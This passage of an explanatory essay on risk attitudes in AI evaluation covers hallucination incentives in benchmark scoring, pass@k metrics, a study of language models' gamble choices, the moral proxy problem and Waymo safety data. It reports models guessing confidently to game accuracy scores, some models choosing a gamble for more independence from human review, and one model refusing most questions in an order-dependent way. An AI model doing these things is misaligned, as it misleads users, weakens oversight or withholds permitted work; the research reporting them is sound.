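Positive homogeneity is also open to doubt. It is harmless if doubling the costs only changes the currency. But a firm that can easily absorb a €1,000 accident may go bankrupt over one a thousand times as large, so it has good reason to be more cautious about the larger one. The exponential utility function allows for this. A person with *a* = 0.002 prefers A to B as they stand, but would prefer B if every loss were a tenth of the size. Subadditivity is also hard to interpret when the two costs belong to one machine. A humanoid robot may have one cost for leaning and another for looking away from its target, and nobody can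 run the two separately.

*Beyond P-Values* (Chakraborty, 2026) proposes using tail averages to monitor AI in hospitals. In intensive care, a model that predicts deaths may fail badly on fewer than 5% of patients, such as those with unusual combinations of illnesses, and an average hides these failures even when they affect treatment decisions. The paper simulates a year of a model's use, during which the frequency of the predicted outcome gradually changes. The model's AUC stays near 0.83, but its calibration error, the gap between predicted and actual risks, rises from 0.02 to 0.12, and its average loss over the worst 5% of cases rises from 0.08 to 0.28. Both the calibration error and the tail loss exceed their safety limits by month six.

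The simulation gives good reason to monitor more than the AUC, but less reason to monitor the tail average, because the calibration error alone would have revealed the problem. Chakraborty writes the average over the worst 5% of cases as CVaR₀.₉₅, while other researchers label the same average 0.05, so a hospital comparing two CVaR figures should check which cases each one covers.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

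Tests of language models usually give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing scores *p* points on average and abstaining scores none. A guess can't lower the score, so a model gets its highest expected score by always answering.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs *L* points, guessing earns on average

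*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

This is above zero when *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of *t*, the examiner sets *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*) and solves for the penalty:

*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1 point, 75% needs 3 and 90% needs 9.

The same reasoning gave the threshold for a sepsis alarm, and the penalty is also a weight on one type of error. A model that follows the rule exactly is still risk-neutral in points. A risk-averse model would also abstain when its confidence was slightly above *t*.

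Right-or-wrong scoring is risk-seeking, however, when outcomes are measured by their value to the user. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the user, no answer is worth 0, and a wrong answer is worth −3 because she will act on it. The test scores these outcomes 1, 0 and 0. Plotted against the user's values, the score is flat from −3 to 0 and then rises, so it bends upwards like a risk-seeking person's utility function. A model that maximises the score will take gambles that the user would refuse, because a wrong answer scores no worse than no answer.

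Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this incentive to explain why language models still confidently state falsehoods. During pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, but some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern it could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the documents appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, even if the documents contain no errors. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but developers judge the result with tests that rarely give credit for doing so. Of the ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit and one gave partial credit.

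OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than the other model, although it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer loses *L* points, the scores per 100 questions are 24 − 75*L* for o4-mini and 22 − 26*L* for the other model. These are equal when *L* is about 0.04, so o4-mini is better only for someone who thinks a wrong answer does almost no harm. With a penalty of 1 point, the scores are −51 and −4, and a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would beat both models with a score of 0.

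### Replies to the argument

The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* comments that the idea isn't new, and that the only new claim is that changes to training and evaluation could fix the problem. Kalai and colleagues largely agree. Some school examinations have long deducted marks for wrong answers, and earlier researchers had built special tests for hallucination. But Kalai and colleagues argue that a few special tests have little influence while the headline benchmarks reward guessing, so they want to change how those benchmarks are scored.

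It is harder to establish how much of the problem comes from the scoring. The mathematics proves that guessing raises an accuracy score, and the SimpleQA figures show that accuracy can rank a model that guesses above one that abstains. Neither proves that developers trained their models to guess because of the benchmarks. Proving that would require comparing two models that differ only in the scoring rule their developers used, and Kalai and colleagues did not train such a pair. OpenAI writes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

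Human ratings may also be part of the cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts the argument about guessing and adds that developers train many models on human ratings of their answers. Raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a model can learn to sound sure even when it is wrong. Developers would have to address this even if they fixed every benchmark.

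No single penalty suits every question, because some errors do more harm than others. In April 2026 the same four researchers published a revised version of their work in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, which notes that a made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. They propose stating the scoring rule in the question, for example by telling the model that "I don't know" earns 75% of the marks. This has the same effect as a penalty of 3 (misprinted as 2 in the 2025 paper), because both make answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. A model that knows the rule can guess in an exam and say "I don't know" when errors would do more harm.

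They tested whether such a rule would encourage developers to adopt a simple remedy for hallucination. A model answers each question twice, gives the first answer if it judges that the two agree, and otherwise abstains. They tried this on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four models that were current in late 2025.

| | Accuracy, no rule stated: without remedy → with remedy | Score with a stated penalty of 1: without remedy → with remedy |
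|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The remedy lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who wanted to lead an accuracy table would have rejected it. But it raised every score when a penalty was stated. It also helped slightly when the stated penalty was zero, though in that condition the researchers had changed the remedy so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained.

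With penalties of 3 and 9, and without the remedy, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. The researchers call this overconfidence, meaning that the models' guesses were right less often than their behaviour implied. But such scores could also come from a model that had the right probabilities and gave too little weight to the penalty. Both mistakes lead a model to answer too often, but better calibration would correct only overconfidence.

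The researchers also acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model that adjusts well to a written penalty may still misjudge how much an error matters to a patient who asks about a drug without stating one.

Penalties for wrong answers remain unusual. When the *Nature* article appeared, the large majority of the popular benchmarks checked for it still scored answers as right or wrong. The article mentions one recent exception, a "net score" that adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. This sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50% on every question, which the article describes as better than zero but unsuitable for many uses. Some testers now publish a separate hallucination rate. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, the rate is calculated from the questions a model did not answer correctly, as the share it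 answered wrongly instead of declining. The website Live in the Future lists rates of 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures are second-hand, but if they are right, leading models still differ greatly in how readily they guess.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, often produce different results when they attempt the same task again. Testers can combine repeated attempts in two ways. Pass@*k* is the share of tasks on which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Pass^*k* is the share on which all *k* succeed. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, then for that task

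pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

pass^*k* = *p*^*k*

and the agent's overall scores are the averages over all tasks.

Suppose two agents both succeed in 70% of attempts. The first has a 70% chance of solving each task. The second always solves the same 70% of the tasks and never solves the rest.

| | Average success | Pass@8 | Pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% chance on every task | 70% | 99.99% | 5.8% |
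| Always solves the same 70% of tasks | 70% | 70% | 70% |

A benchmark that runs each task once would give the two agents about the same score. METR's 80% time horizon is stricter than its 50% horizon, but it would not distinguish them either, because it is based on success rates across many tasks and does not measure whether an agent fails the same tasks each time.

Which agent is better depends on what happens to failed attempts. A programmer with a reliable automatic test can run the first agent eight times, discard the failures and almost always end up with a working program, so pass@8 is a good measure for her. It would be misleading for a shop that lets an agent handle refunds, because each customer gets one attempt and nobody discards the bad ones. If the same kind of request comes in eight times, the first agent has only a 5.8% chance of handling all eight correctly. The second agent's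 failures are at least predictable, so once the shop knows which requests that agent can't handle, it can send them to a person.

Of the two metrics, pass^*k* is the more risk-seeking in terms of the number of successful attempts. Both agents average 5.6 successes in eight attempts at a randomly chosen task, but the first usually gets close to that number, while the second gets either eight or none. Pass^8 favours the second agent, whose results are more spread out, because seven successes out of eight earn no credit. The first agent does better on pass@8, where one success earns full credit and further successes add nothing. A cautious shop manager can still reasonably choose pass^8. If one failure spoils the whole series, seven successes are worth little more to her than none, so the number of successes is the wrong measure of her risk.

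The formulas also assume that attempts are independent. If an agent tends to repeat an earlier mistake, extra attempts help less than the formula for pass@*k* predicts, so testers should run the repeated attempts instead of calculating their result from one average.

### How language models choose between gambles

A metric's attitude to risk follows from its formula. A trained model's attitude may differ, and only observing its choices can show this. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) tests nine language models in this way, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Most of the tests offer a choice between a certain payoff and a gamble with two equally likely payoffs. The researchers vary the certain payoff to find the model's certainty equivalent, the amount at which it switches between the two options. A model is risk-averse if its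 certainty equivalent is lower than the gamble's average payoff.

In the simplest test, the gamble pays 20 tokens or nothing, and the certain payoff ranges from 5 to 15 tokens. The researchers present each choice 50 times. They count a certainty equivalent of about 9.5 as risk-neutral, because the offers come in whole tokens and a risk-neutral model may switch from the gamble to the certain payoff between 9 and 10. Among OpenAI's full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The newer models also changed their choices less when the researchers reworded the question or swapped the order of the options.

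Claude Opus 5 was an exception among the leading models. When the researchers repeated the same question, its certainty equivalent had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens, compared with less than 0.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. (The text of the paper calls Opus 5 more stable, but its own figures show the reverse.)

Models that were risk-neutral in a small game did not always remain so with larger sums. The researchers raised a gamble's average payoff from $10 to $10 million, keeping its proportions the same. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral at $10, but at $10 million it would give up about 8% of the average payoff to avoid the gamble. That share rose from about 5% to 15% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, and from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5. Under positive homogeneity, the shares would have stayed constant. An investor who tested one of these models on a small account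 could therefore find it considerably more cautious with a whole portfolio.

Some models also switched at different points depending on whose tokens were at stake. Kimi K3 switched at 9.60 tokens when it played for itself and at 7.76 when it played for a human. For Opus 5, the figures were 9.10 and 7.98. GPT-5.6 Sol switched at 9.50 whether the tokens were for itself, a human or another AI.

The researchers then put the gambles into thirteen realistic scenarios. Most models stayed close to risk-neutral in most of them, but Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six. In one scenario, a pension fund for teachers can choose a certain return of 5.5% a year or a gamble that returns either 12% or 2% and averages 7%. Opus 5 calculated that the gamble had the higher average but still declined it, on the grounds that the fund owes fixed pensions and a shortfall would hurt people who couldn't make up the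 loss. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also strongly risk-averse in this scenario.

Another scenario offers an AI system a choice between a guaranteed low level of independence from human review and a gamble with a higher average level. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol compared the averages and chose the gamble. Opus 5 replied that it didn't value independence for its own sake and chose the guaranteed option. The test counts this as risk aversion, but a model that places no value on more independence could make the same choice without disliking risk. Mikaelson and colleagues concede that, in general, their measure can't separate a model's attitude to risk from how much it values each additional unit of the payoff.

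The main analysis excludes Claude Opus 5.5 because it refused so many of the questions. In the independence scenario, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the certain option came first. Because the refusals depended so heavily on the order of the options, a deployer would be mistaken to treat them as caution.

To find out why newer models are closer to risk-neutral, the researchers compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families and examined the explanations that accompanied their choices. In six of the families, the newer model departed less often from the option with the higher average. Most of the older models could calculate the average, but details of the scenario more often overrode it in their choices. When OpenAI's models chose the option with the higher average, the share of explanations that ignored the scenario rose from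 35% for the older model to 93% for the newer one. The researchers acknowledge that such explanations may not reflect how a model actually reached its choice.

The study doesn't test whether years of training on averaged scores have made the models risk-neutral, because the researchers compared finished models and did not vary the metrics used to build them. Opus 5 is a recent, capable model, and it is not risk-neutral. A model that ranks gambles by their average outcomes can still answer too many factual questions if it overestimates how often it is right or if its training never penalized wrong answers.

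The gambles were also hypothetical and had even odds, whereas many safety decisions involve a small chance of a very large loss. The researchers plan to test whether the profiles predict how models behave as agents. Until then, a company that wants a cautious agent should observe it on the company's own tasks, at the stakes it will face.

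## Who bears the risk that an average hides

A company that runs an automated system sees the combined outcomes of all its users, while each user experiences her own. The company and a user can therefore want the system to handle risk differently, even if they agree on how likely and how bad every outcome is.

### One use and a million uses

Suppose a system can take an action that gains its user 10 with probability 0.99 and loses her 900 with probability 0.01. The average gain is

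0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 900 = 0.9

so a risk-neutral system would always take it. The standard deviation, which measures how far outcomes typically lie from the average, is 910 × √(0.99 × 0.01), or about 90.5. That is a hundred times the average gain.

Over *n* independent uses, the expected total grows in proportion to *n*, but the standard deviation grows only in proportion to √*n*.

| Independent uses | Expected total | Standard deviation | Chance of an overall loss |
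|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90.5 | 1% |
| 100 | 90 | 905 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,050 | 17% |
| 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 90,500 | practically zero |

A designer who adds up a million uses can expect a gain of about 900,000. For the designer to lose overall, the total would have to fall about ten standard deviations below that, which in practice never happens. To that designer, refusing the action looks like giving up the expected gain.

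A user who takes the action once will probably gain 10, but she has a 1% chance of losing 900. Even mild caution could lead her to refuse. If her utility function is exponential, she will refuse if she would pay at least about 1 to avoid a fair coin toss to win or lose 100. A tail average over the worst 1% of uses, which is −900, would also count heavily against the action. Moderate repetition doesn't help her either, since after a hundred uses she has a 26% chance of being behind.

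The designer's near-certain gain includes about 10,000 losses of 900. Adding the uses together removes most of the uncertainty about the total but doesn't make any of those losses smaller. Insurance could spread these losses across users. If every user paid 9.1 into a fund that paid 910 to each user who lost, everyone would end up with about 0.9 and nobody would have a reason to refuse. But somebody has to set up the fund, and a payment can't undo a death or a missed cancer.

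### The moral proxy problem

In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma asks whose point of view should guide a machine's risky choices, a question she calls the moral proxy problem.

1. Machines such as self-driving cars can't yet bear moral responsibility, so they act on behalf of people, as their "moral proxies".
2. Those people could be "low-level agents", who would have faced each choice themselves if there were no machine, such as drivers. Or they could be "high-level agents", who control many machines' choices at once, such as designers and regulators.
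3. Designers usually aim to maximise the expected value of a machine's objective, which makes the machine risk-neutral about that objective.
4. Someone who faces a single choice can reasonably be risk-averse, even when every unit at stake is equally valuable, as with lives.
5. Someone who settles a large number of independent choices at once can't reasonably be very risk-averse about each, because the option with the better average will almost certainly do better in total.

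A machine acting for low-level agents should therefore sometimes be risk-averse, while one acting for high-level agents should be risk-neutral. Designers who follow standard practice build risk-neutral machines, so they side with the high-level agents, usually without saying so.

Thoma supports the last two premises with the example of an automated rescue centre that has one team and two accidents. At the first accident, the team is certain to save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody, an average of 1.5. Thoma expects many people to choose the first accident and sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. If the chance of saving three were only 34%, the second accident would still have the higher average, but choosing the first would seem even more reasonable. However, if a designer has to settle a hundred such choices with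 one rule, at the original 50% odds, always choosing the second accident saves 150 people on average, compared with 100 for always choosing the first, and the chance of it saving fewer than 100 is less than 0.5%.

The fourth premise is open to objection in this example because the rescue coordinator isn't one of the people in danger. Suppose one person is in danger at the first accident and three are at the second, and a person knows only that she will be one of the four. She has a 25% chance of survival if the team goes to the first accident and 37.5% if it goes to the second. However much she dislikes risk, she should want the team to go to the second, because her only possible outcomes are survival and death. The coordinator's caution protects him from a day on which he saves nobody, but it lowers the average chance of survival among the people he serves. The premise is more secure in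 the million-use example, where the user is risking her own money. The case for a risk-averse machine is therefore strongest when the user bears the loss herself.

Both answers to the moral proxy problem have drawbacks. In another of Thoma's examples, a self-driving car approaches someone stumbling at the roadside. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of killing two people in another car. Thoma thinks many drivers would stay in lane to rule out killing two. Over 100,000 such situations, a fleet that always stayed in lane would kill about 300 people, and one that always changed lanes about 200. A designer who follows the drivers' preference accepts about 100 more deaths.

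The high-level answer avoids those deaths, but it gives companies or governments control over choices that individuals used to make. Users may also have to bear the results of choices they would never have made. Thoma adds that it is hard to share responsibility between designers and users if each can justify a different choice. It seems unfair to blame a user for a gamble that makes sense only across a whole fleet, or a designer for the extra deaths that come from following users' wishes. She thinks designers have to settle on one answer for each application, but she doesn't claim that the same answer is right for all of them.

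### When losses are correlated or repeated

Thoma's fifth premise applies to independent choices, and she says so. If the outcomes are correlated, the total is much less predictable. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of one use, here 90.5, and *ρ* the correlation between any two uses, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. Then

standard deviation of the total = *σ* × √(*n* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*))

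For a million uses, a correlation of 0.01 between outcomes raises the standard deviation of the total from about 90,500 to about 9 million, ten times the expected gain. If a single fault can make every use fail, the designer faces a 1% chance of losing 900 million. She then has the same reason for caution as the single user, though every figure is a million times larger.

Copies of the same software can easily fail together. Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that putting one computer driver in every car lets the whole fleet learn from each car's experience, but also lets a bad update or a power cut disable hundreds of cars at once. In December 2025, a fire at a San Francisco substation cut power to more than 137,000 customers and put traffic lights out. Many of Waymo's robotaxis stopped in the road. According to GSMinfo's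 *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or longer nearly 1,600 times that day. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another delayed firefighters on their way to the substation. An average over ordinary days, when the cars' problems are mostly unrelated, would have been a poor guide to the risk that day.

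Repeated risks to the same person can count for or against risk neutrality. Thoma accepts in a footnote that someone who often faces a risky choice may have reason to be risk-neutral about it, because their gains and losses will even out. But with the figures above, evening out takes far more than 10,000 uses, and the user might run out of money first.

Losses that depend on who the user is never even out. Suppose 10,000 people each use the system 100 times, and it always fails for the same 100 people, perhaps because it misreads something in their records. The other 9,900 people gain 1,000 each, and these 100 lose 90,000 each. The total is 900,000 with no random variation, so the designer's results look more dependable than before, although these 100 people were certain to lose. The designer would see the problem by counting results by person instead of by use.

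### Matching the person who decides

In *Alignment of AI Systems' Risk Attitudes, and Four Real-Life Examples*, the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell (2025) argues that a system's risk attitude should match the decision-maker's. People can check the facts a system supplies, but they can't check its recommendations against a "right" risk attitude, because none exists. A recommendation that reflects someone else's risk attitude is therefore of little use to the decision-maker, even if its facts are correct.

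Paté-Cornell gives several reasons why a system's attitude to risk might differ from its user's. The designer may not know who will use the system, or may have built it for a group whose members disagree. The system may also have been trained on decisions that other people made in different circumstances. To fix a mismatch, somebody has to find out both attitudes and be able to change the system's. Patients can rarely do any of this, and Paté-Cornell worries that they will do what the system recommends because it has more information than they do.

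One of Paté-Cornell's examples is a patient whose mammogram was essentially negative apart from a minor imaging problem. A needle biopsy was also negative, but the image was still slightly unclear, and an AI system recommended a surgical test. She describes the system as risk-averse and says it apparently relied on the risk to the general population. The patient was less risk-averse and knew more about her own health and family history. After a second medical opinion she declined the surgery, and 25 years later she was still free of cancer.

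This example shows why a patient might reasonably reject such a recommendation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of her attitude to risk. Her family history gave her a different estimate of the chance of cancer, and she minded the pain of recovery. Surgery carries a risk of infection, so a very risk-averse patient might have declined it too. Paté-Cornell says the decision turned out to be right, but one good outcome can't establish that it was right given what the patient knew at the time. A system that showed her its estimate of the risk separately from its recommendation would have let her correct either one.

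Paté-Cornell also imagines a self-driving car with a knob that lets the passenger choose a level of risk aversion. She notes that liability issues might arise if the car had an accident while the knob was set to a high tolerance for risk. The manufacturer could argue that the passenger had asked for riskier driving. The passenger could reply that the manufacturer had offered the setting, and that she couldn't know what it would make the car do in an emergency.

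Even if the courts settled that question, the knob would still change the risk to pedestrians, who have no say in its setting. Thoma cites a related argument by Gogoll and Müller that passengers might each choose a selfish setting even though they would all prefer that everyone chose an altruistic one. Paté-Cornell advises car designers to consider the risk attitude of their expected customers. That would suit an investment tool that risks only the customer's savings, but a car also endangers people who aren't customers.

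### A lower total with new victims

Regulators and carmakers often compare the total harm from automated vehicles with the harm that human drivers would have caused. Koopman, a safety engineer, and Widen, a legal scholar, call this a net risk metric. They accept that automated vehicles must do at least as well as human drivers on it, but they think good results on it are not enough.

Koopman and Widen's central objection is that total harm can fall while one group's risk rises. They quote the researcher Noah Goodall's example of a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. It saves a net 900 lives but shifts risk from car occupants to pedestrians. Koopman and Widen expect the public to reject such a transfer, especially if it harms a vulnerable group such as children, road workers or people with disabilities. They cite a European Commission report that recommends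 that no category of road user face a higher risk than before.

Two of their other objections concern fault and the choice of comparison.

Fewer total deaths don't excuse negligent driving. Koopman and Widen write that someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". In one of their hypothetical cases, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but every remaining death is caused by an automated vehicle rolling through a stop sign. Pedestrians as a whole are much safer, so no risk has moved to another group. The objection is that the manufacturer could have prevented the remaining deaths by making its cars obey the law.

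The comparison can also give the computer driver credit that belongs to other equipment. If new automated cars have automatic emergency braking and most older cars don't, the new cars may have fewer crashes even if their software drives worse than a person would in the same car. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. It makes no difference to a pedestrian which part of the car prevented the crash, but a regulator would want to know, because requiring automatic emergency braking in every new car might save more lives than replacing the drivers.

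Much of this is a prediction about what the public will accept, and most of the examples are invented. Refusing every transfer of risk would also mean 900 more deaths in Goodall's example, and Koopman and Widen concede that avoiding transfers can limit the benefit of the technology. A milder rule would let a regulator approve the vehicle on condition that its maker brought the risk to pedestrians back down by a fixed date. The regulator could enforce this only if the maker reported injuries separately for each group.

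### The safety record of Waymo's robotaxis

The best reply to these criticisms is that fewer injuries are a real gain, and that every year of delay allows injuries the technology could have prevented. Waymo's own figures run to the end of June 2026 and cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. They compare the company's crashes, regardless of fault, with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance on similar streets.

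| Crashes with injuries | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | about 1,023 | about 182 | −82% |
| Involving pedestrians | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Involving cyclists | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Involving motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| Front-to-rear between vehicles | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Crashes with serious or fatal injuries fell by 95%, to about three where human drivers would be expected to have about 58. Pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists are all safer, which answers much of the objection about transferring risk. The conflict between designers and users is also smaller. In the example with a loss of 900, the user has to accept a small chance of a severe loss to get a better average. On Waymo's figures, average outcomes have improved and severe ones have improved more, so a risk-averse pedestrian has at least as much reason to welcome the change as a risk-neutral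 regulator.

Waymo has to estimate the crash figures for human drivers. It raises the expected number of injury crashes because people don't report about 32% of them to the police. Without that adjustment, the overall reduction would still be large, at about 74% instead of 82%.

Independent researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research institute of US car insurers, reached similar conclusions from earlier data on Waymo and human drivers in four cities. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile that people would normally report to the police. In three of the cities, the reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin the rate was 4% higher, though on a small sample. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study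 finds* gives the overall reduction in injury crashes as 81%. IIHS studied only Waymo because other companies don't have to publish how far their cars drive, and its president said that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports two limits of the IIHS comparison. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways during the study period. They also often travel empty, so fewer people can be hurt in a crash, which lowers the injury rate even if the driving is no better. But empty seats can't explain why the cars injure so few pedestrians.

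Deaths are harder to assess. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* notes that Waymo has not driven far enough to report fatal crashes separately. Koopman and Widen cite a US average of one death per 74 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have caused about four deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles, which is too few for a precise comparison.

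Koopman also says, in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), that aggregate safety dashboards can serve as public relations material that plays down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. For example, Waymo's injury figures would not include any patient harmed by the ambulance's 40-minute wait in San Francisco.

In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", as SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* reports. Three Waymo cars had driven into a construction zone, and the next day another tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. The department said that Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, according to Сега's *Waymo спря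 безпилотните таксита след инциденти*. Waymo suspended freeway rides in every market and recalled 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet. The recall filing lists eleven incidents in closed lanes, none of which caused a collision or an injury, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*.

Road workers are one of the vulnerable groups that Koopman and Widen list, but Waymo's published figures don't report their injuries separately, and its comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. Human drivers also hit road workers, so the incidents do not prove that Waymo's cars put them at higher risk than human drivers do. To find out, regulators would need to compare how often each kind of driver enters a closed lane per mile of freeway, which they could do without waiting for enough workers to be injured.

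## How optimising for a metric can change the risks people accept

People's attitudes to risk may change as they use a system, a possibility left out of the arguments so far. After a year, someone may accept risks that she would have refused at the start. If designers then treat her behaviour as a guide to what users want, the first system's metric will influence the metric for the next one.

### The loop in five steps

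Imagine a carmaker that sells a driver-assistance system, which steers and brakes while the driver watches the road and takes over when necessary.

1. *Preferences inform a metric.* Buyers want a car that rarely needs rescuing, so the carmaker judges candidate systems by how often drivers have to take over.
2. *The metric selects a system.* The carmaker releases the candidate with the fewest takeovers.
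3. *The system changes what people experience and see measured.* Drivers have long, uneventful trips, and the carmaker advertises a falling takeover rate.
4. *People revise what they rely on and tolerate.* Drivers look away from the road more often.
5. *What they now tolerate informs the next metric.* Drivers who are used to looking away find warnings annoying, so the carmaker starts to reward systems that give fewer of them.

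In this example, the metric can improve while the danger grows. When drivers pay less attention, they miss some of the moments when they should take over, so the takeover rate falls.

A toy model illustrates why the strength of the loop's feedback matters. Let the considered risk be what drivers would accept after weighing good evidence at leisure, and the tolerated risk be what they put up with in practice. Suppose the tolerated risk starts 10 serious errors per million miles above the considered risk, and each turn of the loop multiplies this gap by *g*. After *n* turns, the gap is 10 × *g*ⁿ.

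| Turns of the loop | Gap if *g* = 0.5 | Gap if *g* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 12 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 14.4 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 61.9 |

If *g* is below 1, the gap shrinks, but if *g* is above 1, a small initial gap keeps growing, at least until something outside the model intervenes, such as a widely reported crash or a new law. If *g* is negative, people overcorrect. At −0.5, for example, drivers who tolerated 10 errors too many would next tolerate 5 too few, then 2.5 too many.

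The number *g* is the product of the strengths of all the links. Suppose that the next metric reflects 80% of any extra tolerance, that the system's behaviour reflects 90% of the change in the metric, and that drivers' tolerance then rises by half as much as the system's risk. Then *g* is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36, so the gap shrinks quickly even though every link has an effect. An experiment that finds a strong effect at one link therefore doesn't show that the whole loop amplifies anything.

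### Three changes that look alike

Suppose a driver watches the road carefully when she buys the car but has stopped a year later, after 400 hours without an incident. She may have changed her belief about the car's reliability, her attitude to risk, or her behaviour while her preferences stayed the same.

Putting numbers on her choice helps to tell these apart. Suppose an hour of watching takes her 1 unit of effort, and a serious mistake by the car is as bad for her as 300 units of effort if she isn't watching. At first she thinks the car makes such a mistake once in 100 hours. Looking away would then be as bad as 3 units of effort an hour on average, so she watches.

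Suppose she held her first estimate about as firmly as if she had seen one mistake in 100 hours of driving. After 400 more hours with no mistakes, her estimate falls to one in 500 hours. The expected loss from looking away is now 0.6 units an hour, so she stops watching. Her belief about the risk has changed, but she weighs effort and crashes exactly as before.

Her behaviour can change while her preferences stay fixed. She still expects one mistake per 100 hours, but she has taken a job that lets her answer email from the car. She now loses 4 units in missed work for each hour she watches, which is more than the 3 she expects to lose by looking away, so she stops watching.

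*Changed risk attitude.* Suppose instead that she always lost 4 units by watching. She used to watch because she disliked risking a loss of 300, even though she would have lost less on average by looking away. After a year she no longer minds the risk, although her estimate of the odds and the other uses she has for her time haven't changed.

An observer would see the same driver looking at her phone in all three cases, but different remedies would work.

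| What changed | What would make her watch again |
|---|---|
| Belief about reliability | Convincing evidence that the car errs once in 100 hours |
| Behaviour under fixed preferences | Taking away the email |
| Risk attitude | Neither of these |

Researchers can test whether people's risk attitudes have changed by offering them the same gamble, with the odds and payoffs stated, before and after they use a system. This test can miss a change, since someone may become bolder in her car but remain cautious with money. She may also drive more boldly because she has come to mind a crash less, which isn't a change in risk attitude.

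If a driver stops watching after a year without a serious mistake by the car, the most natural explanation is that she now believes the car is safer, and that belief is enough to explain her behaviour. The year is evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than it seems. If the car made a serious mistake once every 133 hours on average, a driver would still have about a 5% chance of seeing none in 400 hours. She was also watching for most of that time, so her small corrections may have prevented some of the mistakes she thinks the car would never make.

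### When a model alters its own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default on a loan and charges her a high interest rate, which makes it harder for her to repay. The paper's other examples include traffic forecasts that change traffic and recommendations that shape what people like.

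Ordinary machine learning assumes that the cases come from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model. For a model with weights *θ*, *D*(*θ*) is the distribution of cases that results from using it. They define a model's performative risk as its average loss on the cases it brings about:

PR(*θ*) = average of *ℓ*(*Z*; *θ*) over cases *Z* drawn from *D*(*θ*)

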